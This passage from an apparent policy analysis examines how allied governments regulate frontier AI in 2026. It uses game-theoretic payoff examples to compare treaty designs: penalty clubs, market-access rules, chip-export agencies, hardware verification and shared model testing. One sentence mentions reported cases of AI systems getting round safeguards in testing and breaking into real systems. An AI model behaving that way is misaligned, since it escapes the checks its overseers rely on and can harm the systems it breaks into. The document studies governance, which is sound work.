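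The United States is the oddest case because it signed nothing, yet in June it forced a developer to withdraw two models. LaCasse reports that the White House and major developers formalised a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in September and have now agreed deadlines for parts of it. Developers are to have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and independent committees to review compliance by the end of January 2027. The deadlines are reportedly binding, but nobody has said what happens to a company that misses one.

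This is more concrete on outside evaluation than the Paris Call, which has no dates. Developers sometimes sign when their government does not, as three leading American companies did in Paris. But a company can withdraw its promise, and other governments have no say in what the White House does about a missed deadline.

### Have developers moved?

The argument about undercutting is that one friendly state's looser rule causes developers to relocate their work or other governments to relax their own rules. Both groups do have incentives to do this. *AI Regulation* (2025), by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes governments using AI, privacy and intellectual property law to promote national interests, while companies act strategically and sometimes capture the rules. Governments then face a trade-off, because large differences between their rules encourage arbitrage but also produce fragmentation,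 in which a company has to satisfy many incompatible regimes.

Lancieri and colleagues expect this to push countries with similar interests into clubs, and high stakes and conflicting interests to make harmonisation harder. They draw on the history of competition policy, privacy, intellectual property and cloud computing, so their account is a good guide to what governments and companies might do, but they do not count the AI developers who have moved.

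There seems to be no documented case of a developer moving frontier training to a friendly country to escape a safety testing or reporting duty. Mistral had as much reason to move as any developer, since it wanted the EU to pause its duties on AI models, but it is still based in Paris and signed the EU's code of practice.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because most leading developers are already in the United States, which has no federal testing law, so they have had little reason to leave. A European developer would gain little by moving its training to Osaka, because the AI Act would still apply to any model it sold in France. If the United States passed a strict law on how developers build and use models internally, they might seriously consider moving to Britain or Japan, but we can't tell from what has happened so far how many would go.

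The evidence on copyright is weak. The Getty Images ruling largely leaves developers free to train abroad and sell in Britain, but nobody has named a leading model whose developer chose Singapore or Japan for its copyright law. American developers can also train their models at home and argue that their copying is fair use.

Where rules have visibly changed developers' behaviour, the companies usually kept their laboratories where they were and delayed or withheld releases, as the Centre for the Governance of AI found in the EU and UK. These delayed and withheld releases are a drawback of regulation and explain the fear in London of losing access, but they aren't evidence that Japan's or Singapore's rules attracted any companies.

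### Have other governments loosened theirs?

The evidence here is a little better, though still weak. The clearest statement came from President Macron in December 2023, days after negotiators agreed the AI Act. In a speech in Toulouse, according to the Financial Times, he criticised the Act's rules on foundation models on the grounds that France was level with Britain in AI and the British would not have such rules.

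The speech also shows the limits of that influence. Macron added that France and Britain were both far behind the Americans and the Chinese, which he seemed to think mattered more, and the EU kept the duties.

Copyright is a second example. When the British government proposed a wider copyright exception for AI training in December 2024, it cited more permissive rules abroad. In both cases, politicians used an ally's looser rules to argue for relaxing their own, and domestic opponents or other lawmakers defeated the attempt.

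For most of the decisions to loosen, delay or avoid rules, something else explains more.

| Decision | Best-supported explanation | Part played by a friend's looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| France, Germany and Italy oppose duties on models, 2023 | Hopes for national developers; competition with the US and China | Some, on Macron's account |
| United States revokes its reporting duty, January 2025 | Domestic politics and rivalry with China | None known |
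| Japan passes an AI law without penalties, May 2025 | A lagging domestic industry | None known |
| Britain's frontier bill never appears, 2025–26 | Wish to stay in step with Washington; fear of losing models | Some, but hard to separate from American pressure |
| EU postpones its high-risk rules, 2026 | Missing standards, industry lobbying and growth politics | Little |

Britain is the hardest case to judge. If ministers delayed their bill to align with the Trump administration, as the Guardian's unnamed sources said, an ally's looser policy did influence them. They might have feared tariffs, a quarrel with an ally, or falling behind American companies, and each fear would call for a different remedy.

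In October 2026 the Trump administration told developers to report security incidents, and by early December it had set them deadlines. If British ministers had only been waiting for Washington, this should have made a law easier to propose. On 30 November Prime Minister Burnham warned of a "tipping point" in AI and asked for global cooperation, LaCasse notes, citing the Guardian. A few days later his business secretary still rejected a testing law, giving access to foreign models as the reason. So alignment with Washington was probably not the whole explanation, or had stopped being the main one.

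The EU's delay is easier to explain without reference to other countries. Companies lacked the technical standards they needed, and politicians wanted growth. The EU also left its duties on frontier models unchanged, even though Britain, Singapore and the United States lack such duties. If it had been matching looser rules elsewhere, it would probably have relaxed those duties first.

### Rivals and friends

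Rivalry between the United States and China figured in more of these decisions than any action by a friendly state. Gilad Abiri's essay *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) is the fullest statement of this view. Abiri argues that policymakers have come to believe that removing safety oversight will make their countries dominant in AI and therefore secure. In Abiri's account, each country's attempt to get ahead leaves all of them more exposed, first to information warfare, later to wider access to biological weapons, and eventually to systems nobody can control.

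Abiri mainly objects that giving up safeguards doesn't produce a lasting lead. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that gives up a safeguard to stay ahead may lose its advantage within a year or so and still lack the safeguard. He also disputes that deregulation speeds up innovation, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors.

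The essay is sometimes useful for thinking about allies, but it describes a different mechanism, in which governments fear the United States or China rather than the loss of their developers to Singapore. If Abiri is right, even perfectly loyal allies would be tempted to drop their safeguards, and stopping them from undercutting one another would not remove the main cause. Vance's speech in Paris and Reynolds's remarks about a race between the two powers both fit this reading.

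By December 2026, the EU was enforcing its duties on AI models, South Korea and California had frontier AI laws, and Japan was preparing one. Even the Trump administration had blocked a model. Abiri's earlier statement that policymakers worldwide had embraced deregulation fairly described many speeches in 2025, but it didn't fit these later actions. Rivalry with China continued while governments took them, so it cannot be a sufficient cause of deregulation.

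### Strict rules spread as well

Japan provides the best evidence that a friendly state's strict rule can influence another. Its working group cited the frontier duties in the EU and California and wanted Japan's rules to match them. Macron's remark about Britain is similar evidence, since it also shows a government citing a friend's law as a reason for its own. But the Japanese government is acting on that reasoning, though the Diet hasn't yet voted.

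The theory of fragmentation helps explain why. A developer that already reports to Brussels has little extra work if Japan accepts the same report. Companies that would have resisted the first strict law may therefore want later laws to resemble it, and a government that copies it has less reason to fear that they will leave.

Governments that tighten AI rules in the same year may be reacting to the same news rather than copying each other. Incident reporting is now required in the EU, planned in Japan, demanded in the United States and promised in Paris, but the summer's incidents could have prompted each of these independently. The September call cites recent cases of AI systems getting round safeguards in testing and breaking into real systems.

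Governments that copy rules also tend to leave out the most burdensome parts. Japan's outline copies safety measures and incident reports but penalizes only disobeying an order, not the original lapse. If a race to the top proceeds this way, reporting duties would spread quickly and compulsory testing slowly, if at all.

### Lost members and leaking goods

The evidence that friendly states weaken shared rules by staying out is strong only for the Council of Europe convention, which has not entered into force because too few signatories have ratified it. The damage to the autumn texts, the September call and the Paris Call, is less certain. American support would have made both more useful, since most frontier developers and chip designers are American. But no government is known to have refused to sign because the United States refused, and both texts went ahead.

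Loss of credibility is even harder to show. The clearest harm was that the British institute lost its early access to American models for several weeks in the autumn. That gave every other institute a reason to wonder how long its own access would last, but there is no good evidence yet that any has cooperated less as a result.

The evidence is strongest for restricted goods passing through friendly territory. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy certain advanced chips, but they reportedly rented them from allied and American operators. Tencent expected training to slow once Washington restricted these rentals, which suggests that access to foreign computing had made a real difference.

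This is regulatory arbitrage in the full sense, because the work went where the rule did not apply. But the rule was aimed at China, and the operators who profited were selling computing power to a customer with few other sources. A frontier developer in California has its own chips and a government that does not require testing by law. Until some government gives such a developer a comparable reason to leave, the chip trade is the best available evidence of how quickly companies find gaps between allies' rules.

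## Which agreement designs hold when a friendly state defects

The texts of autumn 2026 place almost no burden on the governments that sign them, so signatories have little reason to leave. A binding agreement, by contrast, would require each member to pay for testing and sometimes hold back a profitable model, while the safety benefits would reach members and outsiders alike. No such agreement exists for frontier AI as of early December 2026, but we can compare designs by working through an invented example and then asking how real states differ from the ones in it.

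### Ten equal states

Suppose ten equal states agree to test frontier models before release and hold back the dangerous ones. A state that complies loses 4, in arbitrary units, and makes every state (including itself) safer by an amount worth 1. If all ten comply, each gets 10 − 4 = 6. If one leaves and the others keep complying, the leaver gets 9, because it loses nothing and still benefits from the other nine. The rest get 9 − 4 = 5. If nobody complies, everyone gets 0.

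A state gains 3 by leaving, whatever the others do, because it saves 4 and loses only the 1 that its own compliance was worth to it. If every state leaves, each gets 0 instead of 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, used the same kind of payoffs to work out how many states a treaty can hold when no outside authority enforces it.

The table changes one feature of the agreement at a time. A state gets 6 if it and all the others stay, so a design deters leaving if the middle column is below 6.

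| Change to the agreement | A state that leaves gets | Each of the other nine gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Treaty void unless all ten stay | 0 | 0 |
| Each remaining member imposes a penalty of 0.5 | 4.5 | 5, if punishing is free |
| Market-access rule covering 90% of the leaver's sales | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| The others collect the full cost it saved | 5 | About 5.4 |

### A treaty that lapses if anyone leaves

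Threatening to void the treaty if any state leaves might be the strongest deterrent, since the leaver would get 0, but only if governments believe the threat. Once a state has left, perhaps after an election, the other nine get 5 each if they keep the treaty and 0 if they void it. They will almost certainly keep it, and a government that expects this can leave safely.

Barrett required threats to survive renegotiation, since governments can renegotiate at any time. He also examined a milder punishment, in which the others stop complying until the defector has complied alone for as long as it cheated. Each of the other nine would get 1 during that time but 6 if they forgave the defector at once, so they would forgive it.

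With these payoffs, such threats can hold at most five states together. Each member of a five-state treaty gets 5 − 4 = 1. If one leaves, the other four get 4 − 4 = 0 by carrying on, so they lose nothing by abandoning the treaty too. Five of the ten states could therefore keep a stable treaty. The five outsiders would get 5 each, and one that joined would drop from 5 to 2.

The limit depends on the payoffs. If complying cost 9, the same threats could keep all ten states in the agreement, but each would gain only 1 from it. This illustrates Barrett's result that treaties without outside penalties can be large only when there is little to gain from them. Karp and Simon (2012) showed that this result depends on the particular formulas economists had chosen, and that under other conditions large groups can be stable even when the gains are large. The figure of five is therefore not a forecast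 for AI, but the threat to void a treaty will be weak whenever the remaining members would still gain from keeping it.

In Barrett's model, the limit in a case like this one stays the same even when he assumes that every state keeps every promise it signs, because a state can still decline to sign. Britain could have an excellent record of honouring treaties and still stay out of one on frontier testing.

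### Penalties from the remaining members

Now suppose each remaining member imposes a penalty worth 0.5 on any state outside the agreement, such as a tariff or exclusion from a research programme. Nine penalties take 4.5 from a leaver and leave it with 4.5, so it does better by staying. The total penalty shrinks as members leave.

| Members before one leaves | Staying pays | Leaving pays |
|---|---|---|
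| 10 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.5 |

A state still prefers to stay in a club of eight and is indifferent in a club of seven. If the club is any smaller, members leave until at best five remain, the number Barrett's threat could hold together. Such a club is also hard to start, because an outsider clearly gains by joining only once seven states already belong.

More demanding rules also need larger penalties. If complying reduced a member's payoff by 6, a member of the full group would get 4, while a state that left would still get 4.5. An agreement to pause development for a long time would need much harsher penalties than one that required a few weeks of testing.

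In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) tested the idea with estimates for real economies. Members of his club set a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge the same tariff on everything they import from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and tried 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. With no tariff, no region joined. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, a 3% tariff was enough to achieve all the potential gains. At $100 a ton, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff, because cutting emissions cost them more than the tariff did.

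He estimates that if the other rich countries joined at $25 a ton, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining an agreement without penalties, but would gain $44.1 billion a year by joining one with a 4% tariff on outsiders.

Nordhaus chose tariffs partly because small ones can benefit the country that charges them, while most sanctions also hurt the country imposing them. But his model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and he proposed changing trade law to forbid retaliation. That assumption is hard to defend for the United States, which threatened tariffs in 2025 over digital taxes and platform laws.

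### Market access and collecting the saved cost

A market-access rule like the EU's requires less resolve from members, because they don't have to decide to punish anybody. They keep applying the rule to whatever companies sell in their territory. Suppose the leaver's developers make 90% of their sales in member states and still comply for those sales. The leaver then bears 90% of the cost, or 3.6, and its partial compliance is worth 0.9 to every state, so it gets 9 + 0.9 − 3.6 = 6.3. Its gain from leaving falls from 3 to 0.3. A penalty of only 0.05 from each of the other nine would remove that gain, even if two of them refused to impose it.

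A state that left the agreement and made half its sales at home would gain 1.5, so the rule works best on states with small home markets. The rule may work somewhat better in practice than in this calculation, since a developer that has tested a model for Europe will probably sell the same model at home. But the rule is hard to apply to a model that a company trains and uses only inside its own laboratory.

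Carbon taxes at the border have much the same weakness. Nordhaus pointed out that a tax on the carbon in imports would hardly affect American coal power, because the US exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates. Lashkaripour (2025) estimated in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* that adding the best possible carbon border taxes to existing tariffs would deliver only 3.4% of what ideal global carbon pricing could, while a club that penalised outsiders could deliver 33% to 68%.

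In the last design in the table, the other nine states collect whatever the leaver saved, as the global minimum tax was meant to allow. The leaver gets 9 − 4 = 5, and the others share the 4 they collect, so they gain by enforcing the rule. This design would be hard to apply to AI, because collecting the money a developer saved by skipping a safety test doesn't make the model safer. Members could still charge a fee on untested models sold in their markets, to remove the commercial advantage of skipping the test.

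### When punishing a friend is costly

So far, members have lost nothing by punishing a state that leaves. Suppose instead that each loses 0.3 in trade or military cooperation when it penalises a friend. After one state leaves, a member gets 5 if it does not punish and 4.7 if it does, so each would rather leave the punishment to the others. Deterrence requires at least seven of the nine remaining members to punish. If only six do, the leaver loses 6 × 0.5 = 3 in penalties and ends up with 6, the same as before it left. Norway, which has defence and computing plans with Britain, would be an obvious candidate not to punish if Britain left.

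Members could agree in advance that the penalty for breaking the rules applies automatically unless they vote to suspend it. A government that wanted to excuse a friendly state would then have to do so openly, which some would find embarrassing. Members could still vote to suspend the penalty, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did when it agreed to exempt India from its rules.

The example also assumes that everyone can see who has left. A state that cheats secretly gets 9 if undetected and 4.5 if the others catch and penalise it. It therefore does better by cheating than by complying unless the chance of being caught is above two-thirds. That level of detection is hard to achieve, since Western governments apparently took about four years to discover the sales to the Soviet Union that broke CoCom's rules.

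Rewards avoid some of these problems. If membership brought a benefit worth more than 3 that outsiders couldn't get, no state would gain by leaving, and nobody would have to punish a friend. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies this idea to a pause in AI development agreed by two countries. The country that is behind does as much safety research as the leader, but only while both comply. In the paper's simulation of a 36-month pause, this lowers the probability of a global catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.6%. That makes cooperation more valuable, so the agreement can last longer before one side prefers to break it. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

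Cash is a riskier reward because a majority can vote to redivide it. In Nordhaus's example, three regions share a gain of 300 equally, but two of them can outvote the third and take 110 each, leaving it 80. A new majority can then reopen the deal. Safety research is easier to share because one member can use a result without leaving less for the others.

### When the strongest supplier leaves

Real states have unequal numbers of developers. Suppose one of the ten has twice as many as each of the others, so that its compliance costs 8 and is worth 2 to every state. If all comply, it gets 11 − 8 = 3. If it leaves, it gets 9, or 4.5 after the nine penalties, so the penalty that kept ten equal states in the agreement is too small to keep this one in. A state with more than three times as many developers as each of the others would do worse under full compliance than with no agreement at all.

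This is too pessimistic if a large state also has more to lose from an accident. If the double-sized state values safety twice as highly as the others do, it gets 22 − 8 = 14 by staying and 18 − 4.5 = 13.5 by leaving, so it narrowly prefers to stay. The American government forced two models off the market in June 2026 without any treaty, so it evidently sees some dangers as its own problem.

The large state is harder to punish when it supplies the others. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. Suppose each of the nine gets benefits worth 2 from the supplier's models, and the supplier threatens to cut off any state that penalises it. Each gets 5 if they tolerate its departure and 3 if they punish it, even if imposing the penalty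 does them no other harm, so they will probably tolerate it. The June order showed how quickly a cut-off can happen, though it was not a response to any allied penalty.

Allies have some power over the United States too, since it depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its chips. But the Taiwanese, Japanese and South Korean governments depend on American military support, so they seem very unlikely to withhold chips over a safety test.

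Military value makes restraint harder still. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue more hopefully that mutual restraint is the rational choice for the United States and China. Their argument has some support in Barrett's model, where two states can always sustain a bargain worth making. If either breaks it, the other has little reason to go on alone.

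In the example, safety rises a little with each state that complies. But if one reckless developer could cause a disaster that hurt everyone, a single departure might wipe out the whole benefit. The leaver would then get 0 instead of 9, so it would prefer to stay as long as it trusted the others to stay too. Governments would need reliable verification more than penalties. They would first have to believe in the danger, though, and Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only after a crisis.

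### A conditional safety treaty

After reviewing treaty proposals, Scholefield and colleagues proposed their own. States would agree on a compute threshold, and their AI safety institutes would audit models above it during development, with partial or full access to the models' inner workings. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the developer would have to pause. States would have final responsibility for enforcing the pause. The researchers think the treaty would need both the United States and China.

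The most likely defector is a government that hosts a leading developer and doesn't want to stop it. Its own institute would notice, but might be pressured to keep quiet or soften the finding. Foreign institutes would notice if they had taken part in the audit, which requires access. Britain's AISI lost its access for several weeks in 2026. The proposal would also require cloud companies to report how much computing power their customers use. Those reports could expose an undeclared training run but not a lenient audit.

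A state that ignored an audit would face few consequences. The paper describes trade and sharing AI's benefits as the most promising incentives for joining, but its list of provisions contains no fixed penalty for ignoring an audit. Without one, the treaty resembles the first row of the table, where the state that leaves gets 9.

A stricter draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has an executive council that needs consensus for any action it initiates, so a council member could block action against itself. The draft partly avoids this problem by having the United States and China verify and enforce the agreement in parallel. That would put heavy pressure on Japan or Britain, but if either the United States or China defected, the response would depend mostly on the other.

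### An agency that controls access to chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would check whether each country properly regulates frontier AI training. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips.

Suppose Britain won certification and then stopped enforcing its law. Inspectors could discover this by auditing data centres, and a registry would show where the chips were. Britain would then lose access to new chips, a far harsher penalty than 0.5. Only a few states would be needed to impose it. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Chips already in Britain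 would keep working, so the penalty would take a year or two to hurt.

The exporters are the weak point. If the United States lost its certification, Taiwan would have to stop shipping chips to the country that protects it. The United States could also keep supplying an uncertified ally, and the agency could do little except publicize it.

An agency also needs power over companies, which international inspectors don't automatically have. Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* points out that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, despite its rigorous inspections, cannot compel a company in San Francisco to submit its model evaluations for outside review. Each member would have to pass a law giving the AI agency access to such evaluations. Belfield accepts that the plan would also become less useful if better algorithms let developers train frontier models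 with much less computing power.

Scholefield and colleagues describe a related design in which an international organisation certifies states, and certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This resembles Nordhaus's club, but while a tariff can benefit the importer, a country that shuts out American models loses the use of them. British ministers fear that a testing law would lead to the same loss of access.

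### A joint project led by the United States

Belfield's most ambitious proposal is a public–private partnership in which the US and its allies train frontier models together. It would start with a pilot and gradually absorb other projects. An ally that wanted to defect could help a rival laboratory at home. Its partners would probably notice, since a data centre big enough for frontier training is hard to hide, and they could deny the defector access to the joint models. Few allies would take that risk, so the project should hold them together well.

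It would do much less to restrain the United States. If a president restricted the best models to Americans, allies would know within hours but have no good way to respond. They would be safer if the project kept data centres and copies of the models in several member countries, though this would give thieves more places to steal the models from.

China might also see the partnership as an attempt to win the race. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risks of war and of losing control of AI as high under a purely American national project, though it expects such a project to limit misuse. Belfield argues that including allies would make a project more legitimate and less adversarial than a national one. The allies may see it that way, but it is less clear that China would.

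### Joint development by middle powers

Abecassis and colleagues want countries other than the US and China to build frontier models together. They estimate that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the computing cluster for it $20.6 billion. Most of these countries could not sustain that spending alone. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in these countries.

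The project is mainly about independence, but it could make a safety agreement easier to enforce. In the example, each of the nine states lost 2 when it lost access to the supplier's models. If a joint model reduced that loss to 0.3, the states could collect and share the 8 that the double-sized supplier saved by leaving. Each would end up with about 5.6, compared with 5 if they ignored the departure. Enforcing the rule against the United States would then make sense.

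The most likely defector is a member with a promising AI company of its own, such as France with Mistral. That member might keep its best engineers and chips at home. Its partners would notice missing money or computing power fairly quickly, and could withhold the joint model. But if one of the largest contributors left, the project might collapse, so the other members would be tempted to offer that contributor better terms.

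The partnership could also reduce safety, because it would create another frontier developer, owned by several governments. After spending billions to catch up, those governments might be reluctant to let an AISI delay the launch. Before spending that money, the partnership would need to give an independent tester the power to stop a release.

### Verification built into chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines chips with an extra processor that could prove how each chip has been used. States could verify that a data centre had followed agreed rules without seeing the developer's secrets. The system would also need a design that rival states trust, supervision of the chip factories, and a register of relevant chips and data centres.

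A state could cheat by tampering with the new chips or by secretly collecting ones without the extra processor. International inspectors, other members' staff at the factories and national intelligence agencies would all be looking for this. One proposed check is to closely examine one in every thousand finished devices. This sampling would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, just under the two-thirds needed to deter secret cheating in the example. Other checks would raise the odds. But the sampling would have only about a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100, and a thief might need just one compromised device to extract a powerful model.

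If the technology only detects violations, members still have to punish a friend. Some versions would go further by making chips block work that breaks the agreed rules. Unlike every other design here, this wouldn't depend on governments finding the courage to act. But allies would have to be sure that Washington couldn't use the same mechanism to switch off their data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply some of the security parts, so that no country would have to trust all of them.

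Hardware verification will take time. Scholefield and colleagues rank it as the least feasible of four broad methods, behind inspections, satellite or energy monitoring, and customs and financial records. Older chips would also remain in use for years. An agreement made in 2027 would have to start with the simpler methods.

### Shared testing with mutual recognition

Under the most modest design, AISIs would agree on common tests and accept one another's results. Britain and the United States have already jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the international network has run joint exercises. Members would need to add a legal duty to test and a promise not to repeat tests that another member had done properly.

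Mutual recognition makes complying cheaper. If it halves the cost in the example from 4 to 2, each of ten members gets 8 and a leaver who faces no penalty gets 9, so the gain from leaving falls from 3 to 1. With the penalty of 0.5, a state now prefers to stay in a group of as few as four members, down from eight. A small club could therefore start without waiting for most of the world.

The obvious way for a state to defect is to have its testing institute run easy tests, attracting developers who want a quick pass. Other institutes could detect this by repeating a random sample of the tests, and could then stop accepting that institute's results. Developers it had tested would have to pay for another test before selling elsewhere. This penalty is credible because the other members lose little by imposing it and have a direct interest in avoiding bad tests.

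Members should recognise each other's test results but keep the right to decide how to respond. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British institute's own warning that evaluations cannot yet certify a model as safe. If Japan's institute found that a model gave some help with cyberattacks, Singapore might allow its sale with extra safeguards while the EU asked for changes first. They would disagree about the risk, but neither would have to repeat Japan's test.

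Combined with market-access rules, this design should hold Britain, Japan and Singapore to the agreement fairly well. Their developers need foreign customers, and accepting an existing test would weaken the argument that regulation reduces access to models. It would hold the United States less firmly, because American companies have a large home market and the US government can keep foreign testers away from a model until it is on sale. Members willing to go without an untested American model could still refuse to admit it, but they could not make the developer test the model before using it in its own laboratory.
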